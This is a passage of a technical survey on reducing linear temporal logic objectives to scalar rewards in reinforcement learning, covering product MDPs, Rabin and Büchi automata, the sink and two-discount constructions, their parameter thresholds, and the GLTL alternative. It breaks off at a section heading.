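# Faithful reductions from temporal logic objectives to scalar rewards

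## The two kinds of objective and what a faithful reduction requires

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns how to act by trying actions and observing the results. The learning algorithms need a numerical measure of success, usually a reward that the agent receives after each step. The agent aims to maximize a total or average of these rewards. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists have used since the late 1970s to state how a system should behave over time, is another way to specify the task. An LTL formula divides infinite sequences of events into those that fulfil the task and those that do not, and the agent aims to maximize the probability of fulfilling the task.

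Rewards have better learning algorithms than formulas do, but formulas are easier to write and check. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each state, provably converges to optimal behaviour for the most common kind of reward. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) point out that a user can state "always avoid obstacles and reach these targets in this order" directly in the logic and later test whether the learned behaviour complies, whereas with a reward the user has to encode the same objective by hand, transition by transition. A user can write the formula, convert it into a reward and run a standard algorithm, but this works only if whatever maximises the reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. Whether such a conversion exists depends mainly on whether it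 may use the environment's transition probabilities.

### The environment, the policy and the simulator

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a tuple $\mathcal{M} = (S, A, s_0, P, L)$. It has finitely many states, collected in $S$, and finitely many actions, collected in $A$, and it starts in the initial state $s_0$. $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The labelling function $L$ maps each state to the set of basic propositions true there.

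As an example, suppose a robot starts in a hall and must reach a charger while avoiding the stairs. The MDP's three states are hall, charger and stairs. The last two carry the labels *charger* and *stairs*, and the hall has no label. In the hall, the robot can choose a near route or a far route. The near route runs along the top of the stairs and leads to the charger with probability 0.9 and down the stairs with probability 0.1. The far route is safe, but a door on it is often shut, so it leads to the charger with probability 0.2 and back to the hall with probability 0.8. Once the robot reaches the charger or falls down the stairs, it stays there whatever action it takes.

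A run is an infinite sequence $\zeta = s_0 a_0 s_1 a_1 \ldots$ of states and actions. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks the next action, possibly at random, from the run so far; it is memoryless if it depends only on the current state. A robot reaches the charger with probability 0.9 if it always takes the near route and with probability 1 if it always takes the far route. The far route may take many tries, but the chance of finding the door shut $k$ times in a row is $0.8^k$, which shrinks to zero as $k$ grows.

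Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the learner knows the states, the actions and the initial state $s_0$, but not the transition probabilities $P$. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) still makes the same assumption. In place of $P$, the learner has a simulator, which may be the physical robot itself. Alur and colleagues give the simulator two functions. Reset returns it to $s_0$, and step takes an action and returns a next state drawn according to $P$. The learner can also read the labels of the states.

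### Temporal logic formulas and their automata

LTL formulas describe an infinite sequence of labels $w = w_0 w_1 w_2 \ldots$, where each $w_i$ is the set of propositions true at step $i$. The simplest formula is a proposition $b$, which holds of the sequence if $b$ is in $w_0$. The logic combines formulas with "not", "or" and two temporal operators. $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ ("next") holds if $\varphi$ holds of the sequence that starts one step later. $\psi\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi$ ("until") holds if $\varphi$ holds of the sequence that starts at some step $i$, and $\psi$ holds of the sequence that starts at each earlier step. Two common abbreviations are $\mathsf{F}\varphi$ ("eventually"), which is short for $\mathit{true}\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi$, and $\mathsf{G}\varphi$ ("always"), which is short for $\neg\mathsf{F}\neg\varphi$.

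$\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{charger}$ is a reachability objective, and a finite stretch of a run is enough to prove it fulfilled. $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{stairs}$ is a safety objective, and a finite stretch is enough to prove it violated. The robot's whole task is the conjunction of the two. The formula $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}\,b$, "infinitely often $b$", differs from both. It would suit a robot on patrol that has to keep returning to its charger, and no finite stretch of a run settles it either way, since $b$ may always appear again later or never again. The satisfaction probability of a policy $\pi$ for a formula $\varphi$ is

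$$J^{\mathcal{M}}_{\varphi}(\pi) = \Pr{}^{\mathcal{M}}_{\pi}\{\zeta : L(\zeta) \text{ satisfies } \varphi\},$$

where $L(\zeta) = L(s_0)L(s_1)\ldots$ is the sequence of labels along the run. For the robot's task it is 1 under "always far" and 0.9 under "always near".

A formula can be tracked along a run by translating it into a finite automaton that reads the labels one at a time. The omega-regular objectives are the sets of infinite label sequences that such automata can recognise. They include every objective expressible in LTL, along with others. Two types of automaton recur in the literature on rewards.

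A deterministic Rabin automaton has a finite set of states $Q$, an initial state $q_0$, a function $\delta$ that determines the next state from the current state and the label, and a list of pairs $(A_i, R_i)$ of sets of states. It accepts a sequence if, for at least one pair, it visits some state of $A_i$ infinitely often and every state of $R_i$ only finitely often. The robot's task needs only three automaton states: nothing seen yet, charger seen without stairs, and stairs seen. There is a single pair, where $A_1$ contains only the state "charger seen without stairs" and $R_1$ is empty. For the objective "eventually always $b$", two states are enough to record whether the last label contained $b$. The state for labels with $b$ is in $A_1$ and the state for labels without $b$ is in $R_1$, so the automaton accepts if $b$ is present infinitely often and absent only finitely often.

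A Büchi automaton has a simpler rule, with one set of accepting transitions of which at least one must occur infinitely often. This is convenient for turning acceptance into a reward, because there are only good events to count. But deterministic Büchi automata cannot recognise every omega-regular objective ("eventually always $b$" is the standard counterexample). Nondeterministic ones may have several possible next states, and the right choice among them can depend on labels that have not arrived yet, as Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) explain in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their remedy is the limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, whose states fall into two groups. All accepting transitions lie inside the second group, the automaton never leaves that group once it has entered, and every step within it is deterministic. For "eventually always $b$", the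 only choice is when to enter the second group, after which the automaton checks that $b$ always holds. The agent makes that choice as an additional action. Not every limit-deterministic automaton is safe to use in this way, but every omega-regular objective has one for which the agent loses nothing by choosing without knowing future labels. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, call automata of any type with this property "good for MDPs".

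### The product MDP and its end components

The product MDP runs the MDP and the automaton in step, so its states are pairs $(s,q)$ of an MDP state and an automaton state. For a deterministic automaton, the probability of moving from $(s,q)$ to $(s',q')$ under action $a$ is $P(s,a,s')$ if $q' = \delta(q, L(s))$, and zero otherwise. A policy has the same satisfaction probability in the product as in the original MDP, and some optimal policy in the product is memoryless. In the original MDP, that policy needs finite memory to track the automaton's state.

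Whether a run satisfies the objective depends on which state-action pairs it repeats infinitely often. Under any policy, with probability 1, these pairs form an end component, which is a set of state-action pairs of the product that no action in the set can lead out of, and within which the agent can get from any state to any other. Chang and Bansal describe a maximal end component as "a region in which the agent can remain forever". Once inside an end component, the agent has a policy that stays there and visits every pair in it infinitely often. An end component is accepting if it contains a state from some $A_i$ and none from the matching $R_i$ (for a Büchi automaton, if it contains an accepting transition). The highest possible satisfaction probability therefore equals the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component. In the robot's product, the accepting end component consists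 of the charger paired with "charger seen without stairs", while the bottom of the stairs is an end component that is not accepting.

However, staying inside an accepting end component is not enough to satisfy the objective. Suppose the patrol robot has to visit the charger infinitely often. In the hall it can wait or drive to the charger, and from the charger it always drives back to the hall. The hall and charger together form an accepting end component. The hall with only the wait action is a smaller end component within it, and a robot that stays there forever does not satisfy the objective.

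This analysis splits the problem into a part that depends on the size of the probabilities and a part that does not. Finding the end components requires only the support of $P$, the set of transitions with probability above zero. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, stress that the states from which an agent can satisfy the objective with probability 1 depend only on this graph, and that the remaining task is to reach them with the highest probability. That task does depend on the size of the transition probabilities. If each attempt at the far route carried a small chance $q$ of a fall down the stairs, with the chance of reaching the charger still at 0.2, a robot that kept trying would end up down the stairs with probability $q/(0.2+q)$. The far route would be better only if this probability were less than 0.1.

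### Rewards and reward machines

Suppose now that the agent receives reward $r_i$ at step $i$. The most common way to add up the rewards is the discounted sum, with a discount factor $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1:

$$J_{\gamma}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{i} r_i\Big].$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything from step $t$ onward contributes at most $\gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$, so the early part of a run largely decides its value. The limit-average reward has the opposite character:

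$$J_{\mathrm{avg}}(\pi) = \liminf_{t\to\infty}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=0}^{t-1} r_i\Big].$$

Here the rewards from any fixed number of early steps do not affect the value. The definition uses the limit inferior because under some policies the average oscillates forever and has no ordinary limit. Kazemi and colleagues note that a finite MDP with bounded rewards has optimal memoryless policies whose averages converge, so for these policies the ordinary limit would give the same value.

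An ordinary reward function fixes $r_i$ from the current transition $(s_i, a_i, s_{i+1})$ alone. It therefore cannot pay differently for a first and a second visit to the charger. A reward machine can. It is a finite automaton with states $U$, an initial state $u_0$ and two functions:

$$r_i = \delta_r(u_i, (s_i,a_i,s_{i+1})), \qquad u_{i+1} = \delta_u(u_i, (s_i,a_i,s_{i+1})).$$

An ordinary reward function is a reward machine with a single state. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) uses the form given here. Alur and colleagues use a slightly narrower version, in which the update $\delta_u$ reads only the next state.

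An abstract reward machine has the same structure, but both of its functions read only the label of the next state, $L(s_{i+1})$, not the state or action itself. One abstract machine can therefore be used with every MDP that has the same propositions, as an LTL formula can.

### When a translation preserves optimality

Write $\Pi_{\mathrm{opt}}(\mathcal{M}, \varphi)$ for the set of policies that are optimal in $\mathcal{M}$ for an objective $\varphi$, whether $\varphi$ is a formula or a reward. Alur and colleagues define an optimality-preserving specification translation as a computable function that maps the tuple $(S, A, s_0, L, \varphi)$ to a new objective $\varphi'$ such that, for all transition probability functions $P$,

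$$\Pi_{\mathrm{opt}}(\mathcal{M}, \varphi') \subseteq \Pi_{\mathrm{opt}}(\mathcal{M}, \varphi), \qquad \text{where } \mathcal{M} = (S, A, s_0, P, L).$$

The order of the quantifiers is the most important part of this requirement. The translation does not take $P$ as input, so it must produce a single reward that is correct for all possible probabilities. If each $P$ could have its own reward, the task would be nearly trivial for reward machines. Given $P$, graph search and linear programming yield an optimal policy for any omega-regular objective. A reward machine could then give a reward of 1 per step for as long as the agent follows that policy, and 0 forever after the first departure from it. But this reward would be useless, because constructing it requires computing the optimal policy first.

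In the robot example, a reward of 1 on the step that reaches the charger and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.99$, is right for one $P$ and wrong for another. The near route has value 0.9. If the far door is open with probability $p$, always taking the far route has value $p/(1-(1-p)\gamma)$. For $p = 0.2$ this is about 0.96, so the reward correctly favours the far route. For $p = 0.01$ it is about 0.50, so the reward-maximising robot takes the near route and risks the stairs, although the far route still reaches the charger with probability 1. The support of $P$ is the same in both cases. This example rules out one reward with one discount factor, but leaves open whether a different reward would do better.

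The definition requires every policy that is optimal for the reward to be optimal for the formula, because the learner will output some reward-optimal policy without control over which one. The opposite inclusion would be useless, because a reward of 0 at every step satisfies it by making all policies optimal. The required inclusion would hold trivially for a reward with no optimal policy, but finite reward machines always have one, under either way of adding up rewards.

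The two sets don't need to be equal, and they can differ even for good rewards. If the patrol robot waits in the hall once and then shuttles back and forth forever, it satisfies "infinitely often charger" with probability 1. But in a reward machine of the kind Le and colleagues build when the support is known, waiting counts as a departure from the prescribed cycle, and the robot earns 0 from then on. Its policy therefore satisfies the objective without maximising the reward. This is harmless because the policies that maximise the reward also satisfy the objective.

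The definition also does not constrain how a reward ranks suboptimal policies. A reward can rank a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 0.1 above one that satisfies it with probability 0.9 and still preserve optimality, provided that neither maximises the reward. Learners usually stop at a nearly optimal policy, so Alur and colleagues also define a stricter notion, the robust reduction, under which policies close enough to optimal for the reward are close to optimal for the formula.

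### Four choices behind every result

Some theorems prove that a faithful translation exists and others prove that none does, often for what looks like the same pair of objectives. They are compatible because they make different assumptions about what information the translation may use, what the reward may depend on, whether the reward has memory, and how rewards are combined over time.

The translation may be given no information about $P$, as in the definition above, though it is still given the states, actions and labels. It may instead be given the support of $P$, or the full probabilities. Being given the support is a bigger step up from having no information than it looks. A single sample from a simulator shows that a transition is possible, but no finite number of samples proves that a transition is impossible, so sampling can never confirm that a learner has found the whole support.

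The reward may depend on states and actions, or only on labels. Whether it may be tailored to the MDP is a separate question. An abstract reward machine depends only on labels, but one could still pick a different machine for each set of states. A theorem that no single abstract machine works for all MDPs does not rule this out.

A reward function can use no memory, the finite memory of a reward machine, or the entire run so far. The rewards can be combined by a discounted sum or a limit average. In one variant of the discounted sum, the discount factor depends on the state, so the reward at step $i$ is multiplied by $\gamma(s_0)\gamma(s_1)\cdots\gamma(s_{i-1})$.

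A construction is a stronger result when the translation uses less information, while an impossibility theorem is stronger when it holds even for translations that are allowed more. For instance, Le and colleagues prove that memoryless limit-average rewards cannot capture every omega-regular objective even if the translation knows $P$ in full, so the failure must come from the rewards' lack of memory.

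Besides changing the objective, a reduction may enlarge the MDP, as long as the learner can simulate the larger one with the simulator it already has. The learner can simulate the product MDP by stepping the robot and keeping track of the automaton state on its own. It can also simulate an MDP with added chance events. Before each step, it tosses a biased coin and, depending on the result, either passes the action on to the robot or moves to an artificial final state in which all rewards are 0. The learner sets the bias, so it doesn't need to know $P$. Alur and colleagues use this method to replace state-dependent discount factors with a single one, the largest factor $\gamma_{\max}$. They end the run in state $s$ with probability $1 - \gamma(s)/\gamma_{\max}$ and scale up the rewards to match. The policies that are optimal in the enlarged MDP are then optimal in the original one too.

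## Rewards read off the automaton, 2014–2022, and the threshold they depend on

In the early reductions from LTL to rewards, the learner acts in the product MDP and receives a reward whenever the automaton reaches a state that counts toward acceptance. But acceptance depends on which states the automaton reaches infinitely often, whereas sums and averages of rewards depend on how often and how soon it reaches them.

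### Rewards for Rabin pairs

*A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) applied the recipe to deterministic Rabin automata. Each pair $(A_i, R_i)$ has its own reward function on the product, which is positive in the states of $A_i$, negative in the states of $R_i$ and zero elsewhere. The learner maximises the discounted sum of rewards separately for each pair, and the user then checks which of the resulting policies satisfies the formula with probability 1.

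Their theorem covers only formulas that some policy satisfies with probability 1. For at least one pair, every reward-maximising policy also satisfies the formula with probability 1, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough. For all other formulas, they conjectured that suitable weights would yield the highest possible satisfaction probability. In a 5 × 5 grid world where the agent had to visit two regions infinitely often and avoid a third, the method found a satisfying policy.

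Hahn and colleagues showed in 2018 that the theorem is false. In one of their two counterexamples, four cells form a square and the agent can rest or go. Going moves it to the neighbouring cell in the same row with probability $p$ and to the one in the same column with probability $1-p$. The starting cell's row neighbour is labelled $g_0$, its column neighbour $g_1$ and the opposite corner $b$. The formula requires the agent to eventually stay forever in $g_0$ or forever in $g_1$, and never to visit $b$. Going once and then resting satisfies it with probability 1.

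However, $g_0$ and $g_1$ belong to different Rabin pairs. Under the reward for the $g_0$ pair, resting in the $g_1$ cell is worthless, so an agent that lands there moves on and risks entering $b$. Its probability $x$ of ending up in the $g_0$ cell satisfies $x = p + (1-p)^2x$, which gives $x = 1/(2-p)$, or 2/3 for $p = 1/2$. The reward for the other pair gives a satisfaction probability of $1/(1+p)$, so neither reward achieves probability 1. The proof by Sadigh and colleagues relies on a proposition, stated without proof, that a single pair explains acceptance wherever a satisfying policy settles. Here the policy can settle in either cell, and a different pair accepts each.

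The other counterexample has a single pair with $R_1$ empty, so the reward is never negative. A safe action satisfies the formula with probability 1, while a risky action may lead to a cell where accepting transitions are more frequent. If the probability of reaching that cell is above 1/2, the policy with the highest average reward takes the risk, as does the policy with the highest discounted sum for discount factors near 1. Hahn and colleagues explain why with a simple comparison. A policy that is certain to produce an accepting transition every ten steps has an average reward of 0.1. A policy that has a 0.5 probability of producing one at every step, and otherwise never produces any, has a higher average of 0.5 but satisfies the formula with probability only 0.5.

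### The winning sink

The repair by Hahn and colleagues removes the advantage of frequent visits. It starts from a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton of the kind that is safe to use with MDPs, so there is only one type of good event and no choice of pair. The construction then has three steps:

1. Form the product MDP and add a new state $t$, the sink, which the agent can never leave.
2. Choose a number $\zeta$ between 0 and 1. Whenever the agent takes an accepting transition, send it to $t$ with probability $1-\zeta$. With probability $\zeta$ the run continues as it would have done in the product.
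3. Pay a reward of 1 per step in $t$ and 0 everywhere else.

The limit-average reward of a policy is now its probability of reaching the sink. The learner can simulate the sink with a biased coin, without knowing $P$. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches the sink with probability 1, whether it takes one at every step or one in every thousand steps.

The sink can also catch runs that do not satisfy the objective. If a run takes $k$ accepting transitions and then no more, it reaches the sink with probability $1-\zeta^k$, which is at most $k(1-\zeta)$. For a memoryless policy $\sigma$, let $a_\sigma$ be the probability of satisfying the objective in the product and $p_\sigma(\zeta)$ the probability of reaching the sink. Let $f_\sigma$ be the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into the set of states where it will stay forever. Then

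$$a_\sigma \;\le\; p_\sigma(\zeta) \;\le\; a_\sigma + (1-\zeta)\,f_\sigma .$$

The sink probability therefore never understates the satisfaction probability, and the overstatement vanishes as $\zeta$ approaches 1.

The main theorem follows because a finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies. Let $\delta$ be the gap between the highest satisfaction probability and the highest one among policies that are not optimal. Let $f_{\max}$ be the largest value of $f_\sigma$ over all policies and starting states. Any $\zeta$ with

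$$(1-\zeta)\,f_{\max} < \delta$$

is then large enough. A suboptimal policy has a sink probability of at most $a_\sigma + (1-\zeta)f_{\max}$. This is less than $a_\sigma + \delta$, and so less than the sink probability of an optimal policy. Every policy that maximises the chance of reaching the sink is therefore optimal for the objective.

The threshold on $\zeta$ matters only when no policy satisfies the objective with probability 1. If one does, it reaches the sink with probability 1 for every $\zeta$, so any policy that maximises the sink probability must do so too. A policy that could settle somewhere without accepting transitions would reach the sink with probability below 1, so every maximising policy satisfies the objective with probability 1. For every $\zeta$, the construction therefore gives the guarantee stated in the 2014 theorem.

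### An example of the threshold

Suppose the patrol robot, which has to return to a charger infinitely often, first chooses between two routes. Route A crosses a ramp, where the robot breaks down with probability 0.1. If it gets across, it can shuttle safely to and from a charger forever. Route B leads to a charger at the top of the stairs. After each visit, the robot falls down the stairs with probability $q$ and otherwise returns to the charger.

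Route A satisfies the objective with probability 0.9. Route B satisfies it with probability 0 for every $q > 0$, because the robot falls sooner or later. Under the sink construction, route A reaches the sink with probability 0.9 whatever the value of $\zeta$. The sink probability $x$ of route B satisfies $x = (1-\zeta) + \zeta(1-q)x$, since each visit leads to the sink, to a fall or to another visit. Hence

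$$x = \frac{1-\zeta}{1-\zeta+\zeta q}.$$

This is below 0.9 only if $\zeta > 1/(1+9q)$. The general condition of Hahn and colleagues is stricter. It requires $\zeta > 1 - 0.9q$, because Route B has $1/q$ accepting visits on average before the fall and the gap $\delta$ is 0.9.

| Chance of a fall after each visit, $q$ | Exact threshold for $\zeta$ | Threshold from the general condition | Sink probability of route B at $\zeta = 0.99$ |
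|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.526 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.917 | 0.991 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 0.991 | 0.9991 | 0.91 |

With $\zeta = 0.99$, the robot correctly chooses route A in the first two cases but wrongly chooses route B in the third, giving up a satisfaction probability of 0.9 for one of 0. Raising $\zeta$ makes this happen only at smaller $q$ but does not prevent it, because for any $\zeta$ the user picks, the robot chooses route B when $q$ is below $(1-\zeta)/(9\zeta)$. The support of $P$ is the same for all $q$ strictly between 0 and 1, so knowing which transitions are possible does not help the user choose $\zeta$.

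A value of $\zeta$ very close to 1 delays the reward. Even on a perfect patrol, the robot needs $1/(1-\zeta)$ accepting visits on average before it reaches the sink and receives any reward. For $\zeta = 0.9999$, that is 10,000 visits.

Hahn and colleagues tested the effect of $\zeta$ on a model with two chains of states. One chain has accepting transitions along its length but none after it ends. The other has accepting transitions only at its end, where they recur forever. The best policy has satisfaction probability 1, so in theory every $\zeta$ works. But with 20,000 episodes of 80 steps each, Q-learning did not separate the two chains when $\zeta$ was small. The tool mixes evenly between actions with equal estimated values, and the resulting policy satisfied the objective with probability 0.5. At higher values of $\zeta$, the learner chose the right chain and the probability rose to 1.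 Its estimate for the wrong chain fell to the true value of 0 only at $\zeta = 0.9999$.

Their wider experiments provide little evidence about the threshold. They ran the method on 21 models and confirmed the learned probabilities with a model checker that had full access to the MDP. In 19 of these models the highest satisfaction probability is 1, so the theory imposes no lower limit on $\zeta$ there.

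### Two discount factors

The sink construction leaves the learner with an undiscounted problem, on which Q-learning can go wrong. When the patrol robot waits in the hall, for example, the value of waiting without discounting equals the value of being in the hall, and any number satisfies that equation. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if all the estimates start at 1, Q-learning never lowers any of them.

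They therefore drop the sink and use two discount factors on the product MDP. An accepting state pays a reward of $1-\gamma_B$, and the learner multiplies all later rewards by $\gamma_B$. Every other state pays 0 and has the discount factor $\gamma$. Both factors are below 1, and $\gamma_B$ depends on $\gamma$ in such a way that

$$\lim_{\gamma\to 1}\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B} = 0.$$

Setting $1-\gamma_B = \sqrt{1-\gamma}$ is one way to meet this condition. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that, for every memoryless policy, the expected discounted sum converges to the policy's satisfaction probability as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

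The scheme is closely related to the sink. If $\gamma$ were exactly 1, a run with $k$ visits to accepting states would earn

$$(1-\gamma_B)\left(1+\gamma_B+\cdots+\gamma_B^{k-1}\right) = 1-\gamma_B^{k}.$$

This is the probability that a sink with $\zeta = \gamma_B$ would catch the run. The discounted sum therefore gives the learner directly the reward that the sink gives at random and only matches on average, so the learner no longer has to wait for a rare event before it sees a reward. Alur and colleagues mention a follow-up paper by Hahn's group that sets the factor between rewards to exactly 1 for this reason. Bozkurt and colleagues keep it slightly below 1 so that the Q-learning equations have a unique solution.

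The condition on the limit prevents the second factor from bringing back the old preference for frequent visits. Suppose a run visits an accepting state once every $n$ steps, beginning now. Its discounted sum is

$$\frac{1-\gamma_B}{1-\gamma_B\,\gamma^{\,n-1}}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9999$, $\gamma_B = 0.99$ and $n = 10$, this is about 0.92, fairly close to the correct value of 1. If both factors were 0.9999, it would be about 0.10, which is the frequency of the visits. So $1 - \gamma_B$ has to be much larger than $1 - \gamma$.

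The threshold still depends on $q$. If $\gamma$ is close enough to 1 that the steps between visits are negligible, route B has the value $(1-\gamma_B)/(1-\gamma_B+\gamma_B q)$. The robot then chooses route A only if $\gamma_B > 1/(1+9q)$, the same threshold as for $\zeta$.

### What the guarantee says, and what it requires

Alur and colleagues state both results in a common form. Each scheme is a family of reductions, one for each value of a parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1 ($\zeta$ in one scheme, $\gamma$ in the other). For every MDP $\mathcal{M}$ and every LTL formula $\varphi$, there is a threshold $\theta_{\mathcal{M},\varphi} < 1$ such that the reduction preserves optimality for all $\theta \ge \theta_{\mathcal{M},\varphi}$.

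The threshold depends on the MDP, including $P$, so neither scheme is an optimality-preserving translation. In practice, users set the parameter to a large default value, which Alur and colleagues describe as a heuristic. (They also proved that no discounted reward fixed in advance can work for every $P$ on the original MDP, so the fault is not specific to these two designs.)

A user who knows $P$ in full can find the accepting end components, calculate $a_\sigma$ and $f_\sigma$ for every deterministic memoryless policy, and use these values to derive a valid $\zeta$. But this calculation already identifies an optimal policy, so the user no longer needs the reward.

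Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, generalise the two-discount scheme by letting the reward vary with the number of accepting states visited so far. Their theorem again asserts that a suitable upper bound on the rewards and a suitable discount factor exist for each MDP. To choose these values, they assume that the user has partial knowledge of the MDP, namely its number of states and its smallest nonzero transition probability. They call this a common assumption.

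These two numbers give an upper bound on $f_{\max}$. The inequality for the sink probability implies that a policy maximising that probability falls short of the best satisfaction probability by at most $(1-\zeta)f_{\max}$. A user who accepts a small loss can use this bound to choose $\zeta$.

For exact optimality, the threshold on $\zeta$ depends on the gap $\delta$ as well as on the number of states and the smallest nonzero probability. Suppose one action satisfies the objective with probability $0.5+\varepsilon$, and another passes through one accepting state and then satisfies it with probability 0.5. The second action reaches the sink with probability $0.5 + 0.5(1-\zeta)$, so the learner prefers the first action only if $\zeta > 1-2\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this threshold approaches 1, although the number of states stays the same and the smallest nonzero probability stays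 near 0.5.

### Why the Rabin automaton had to go

The working schemes all replaced the Rabin automaton with a Büchi automaton. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022), in *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for some Rabin automata, no reward defined on the Rabin automaton itself would have worked.

They call a reward translation memoryless if the reward for a step depends only on the automaton's transition and a fixed set of parameters. The parameters may depend on the MDP, as $\zeta$ does. The reward must rank policies in the same order as their satisfaction probabilities, up to an error that the parameters can make as small as desired. The sink construction and the construction with two discount factors are both memoryless translations from suitable Büchi automata.

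The proof uses a test MDP with one state and one action for each possible label. Each action always leads to the state with the matching label, so the agent can produce any label sequence after the initial label. Now take several sets of automaton states such that a run is accepting if it visits exactly one of them infinitely often. For each set, some policy steers the automaton into it and keeps it there. All these policies satisfy the objective with probability 1, so they must all be optimal under the reward.

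The next step assumes that the way of adding up rewards is convex, meaning that if several memoryless policies are optimal, so is the policy that picks one of them at random at every step and takes its action. In the test MDP, such a mixture can visit every state in the union of the sets infinitely often. A memoryless translation can therefore exist only if every union of accepting sets is accepting and every union of rejecting sets is rejecting.

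Rabin automata can violate the condition on accepting sets. One example has a central state $q_0$ and two side states, $q_1$ and $q_2$, that each lead straight back to $q_0$. It accepts a run if at least one side state appears only finitely often. Alternating forever between $q_0$ and $q_1$ is accepting, as is alternating forever between $q_0$ and $q_2$, but visiting both side states infinitely often is not. Hahn and colleagues also explain the failure through the opposite objective, which is to visit both side states infinitely often. If a faithful reward existed for the original objective, its negative would be faithful for the opposite one, and some deterministic memoryless policy would be optimal for it. But a deterministic policy needs memory to alternate between the two side states.

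The convexity assumption holds for discounted sums. The paper also lists limit averages as convex, but they are not convex in general. Suppose that staying in either of two states gives a reward of 1 and switching to the other gives 0. The policies "always go to the first state" and "always go to the second state" both have an average of 1, but a policy that chooses between them by a fair coin toss at every step has an average of 0.5.

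For the three-state automaton, the conclusion holds for limit averages anyway. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the average rewards of the loops through $q_1$ and $q_2$. A run that alternates between the loops has the average $(r_1+r_2)/2$. Suppose that in an MDP, chance first decides which of two choices the agent faces. In one case, the agent can repeat the $q_1$ loop forever or alternate, so a faithful reward must satisfy $r_1 > (r_1+r_2)/2$. In the other case, the agent can repeat the $q_2$ loop forever or alternate, so the reward must also satisfy $r_2 > (r_1+r_2)/2$. No values of $r_1$ and $r_2$ meet both conditions, so even full knowledge of $P$ would not help.

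The result is about automata rather than objectives, and it affects only automata with at least two Rabin pairs, because with a single pair the union of accepting sets is always accepting. An objective whose Rabin automaton fails the condition also has a suitable Büchi automaton, for which the sink construction works. It also has a deterministic parity automaton, in which each state has a number and a run is accepting if the largest number that occurs infinitely often is odd. Parity automata have a memoryless translation with parameters, although converting a Rabin automaton into one can increase its size by a factorial factor. The theorem also does not rule out rewards with more memory than the automaton. The limit-average translation of 2024 uses such rewards to avoid a threshold.

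## Geometric LTL, 2017: changing the logic so that a reduction exists

The automaton-based rewards keep the LTL objective but need a parameter whose correct value depends on the unknown transition probabilities. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) changes the objective instead. Its logic, geometric LTL (GLTL), has nearly the same operators as LTL, but each temporal operator has a constant chance of expiring at every step. Every GLTL formula converts into a reward that is correct for all transition probabilities. However, the best policy for a GLTL formula can be very bad for the corresponding LTL formula.

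### Why the right penalty depends on the environment

Littman and colleagues compare specifying a task to writing a program. The MDP is the input, the reward function is the program, and the policy is the output. The same program ought to work on every input, but they argue that reward functions do not meet this requirement, because designers often have to change the reward values when the environment changes.

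The paper's example is a small MDP in which the agent should reach a goal without ever entering a bad state. Action $a_1$ leads to a bad state $b_1$ for one step and then to the goal. Action $a_2$ leads with probability $p$ to another bad state, $b_2$, where the agent stays forever, and otherwise leads through a harmless state to the goal. The probability of success is 0 for $a_1$ and $1-p$ for $a_2$, so $a_2$ is better for every $p$ below 1.

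Suppose the designer pays 1 for reaching the goal and $-r$ for each step in a bad state, with a discount factor $\gamma$. The two actions then have the values

$$V(a_1) = \gamma^2 - \gamma r, \qquad V(a_2) = (1-p)\gamma^2 - \frac{p\,\gamma\, r}{1-\gamma}.$$

If $p < 1-\gamma$, the agent prefers $a_2$ when

$$r > \frac{p\,\gamma(1-\gamma)}{1-\gamma-p}.$$

The paper uses $\gamma = 0.8$. For $p = 0.1$, any penalty above 0.16 works. For $p = 0.19$, the penalty has to exceed 3, and from $p = 0.2$ onward no penalty works. Above $p = 0.2$, increasing $r$ makes $a_2$ even less preferable, because the agent incurs the penalty once under $a_1$ but may incur it forever under $a_2$. At $p = 0.3$, $a_2$ is preferable only if $r$ is below $-0.48$, which means rewarding the agent for being in bad states. A smaller discount factor would fix this case (with $\gamma = 0.5$, any $r$ above 0.375 works), but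 for any given $\gamma$, no penalty works once $p$ reaches $1-\gamma$.

Littman and colleagues conclude that no reward function can express the objective when bad states are unavoidable. Their example gives $b_1$ and $b_2$ the same penalty, so it supports this conclusion only for rewards that depend on nothing but the labels "bad" and "goal". A designer who can tell the two states apart could set a penalty of 1 for $b_1$ and none for $b_2$. With $\gamma = 0.8$, $a_1$ is then worth $-0.16$ and $a_2$ is worth $0.64(1-p)$, which is the right order for every $p$ below 1. Label-based rewards are still the ones that matter for the paper's purpose, since a designer can reuse a specification in a new environment only if it doesn't mention particular states.

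### Operators that expire

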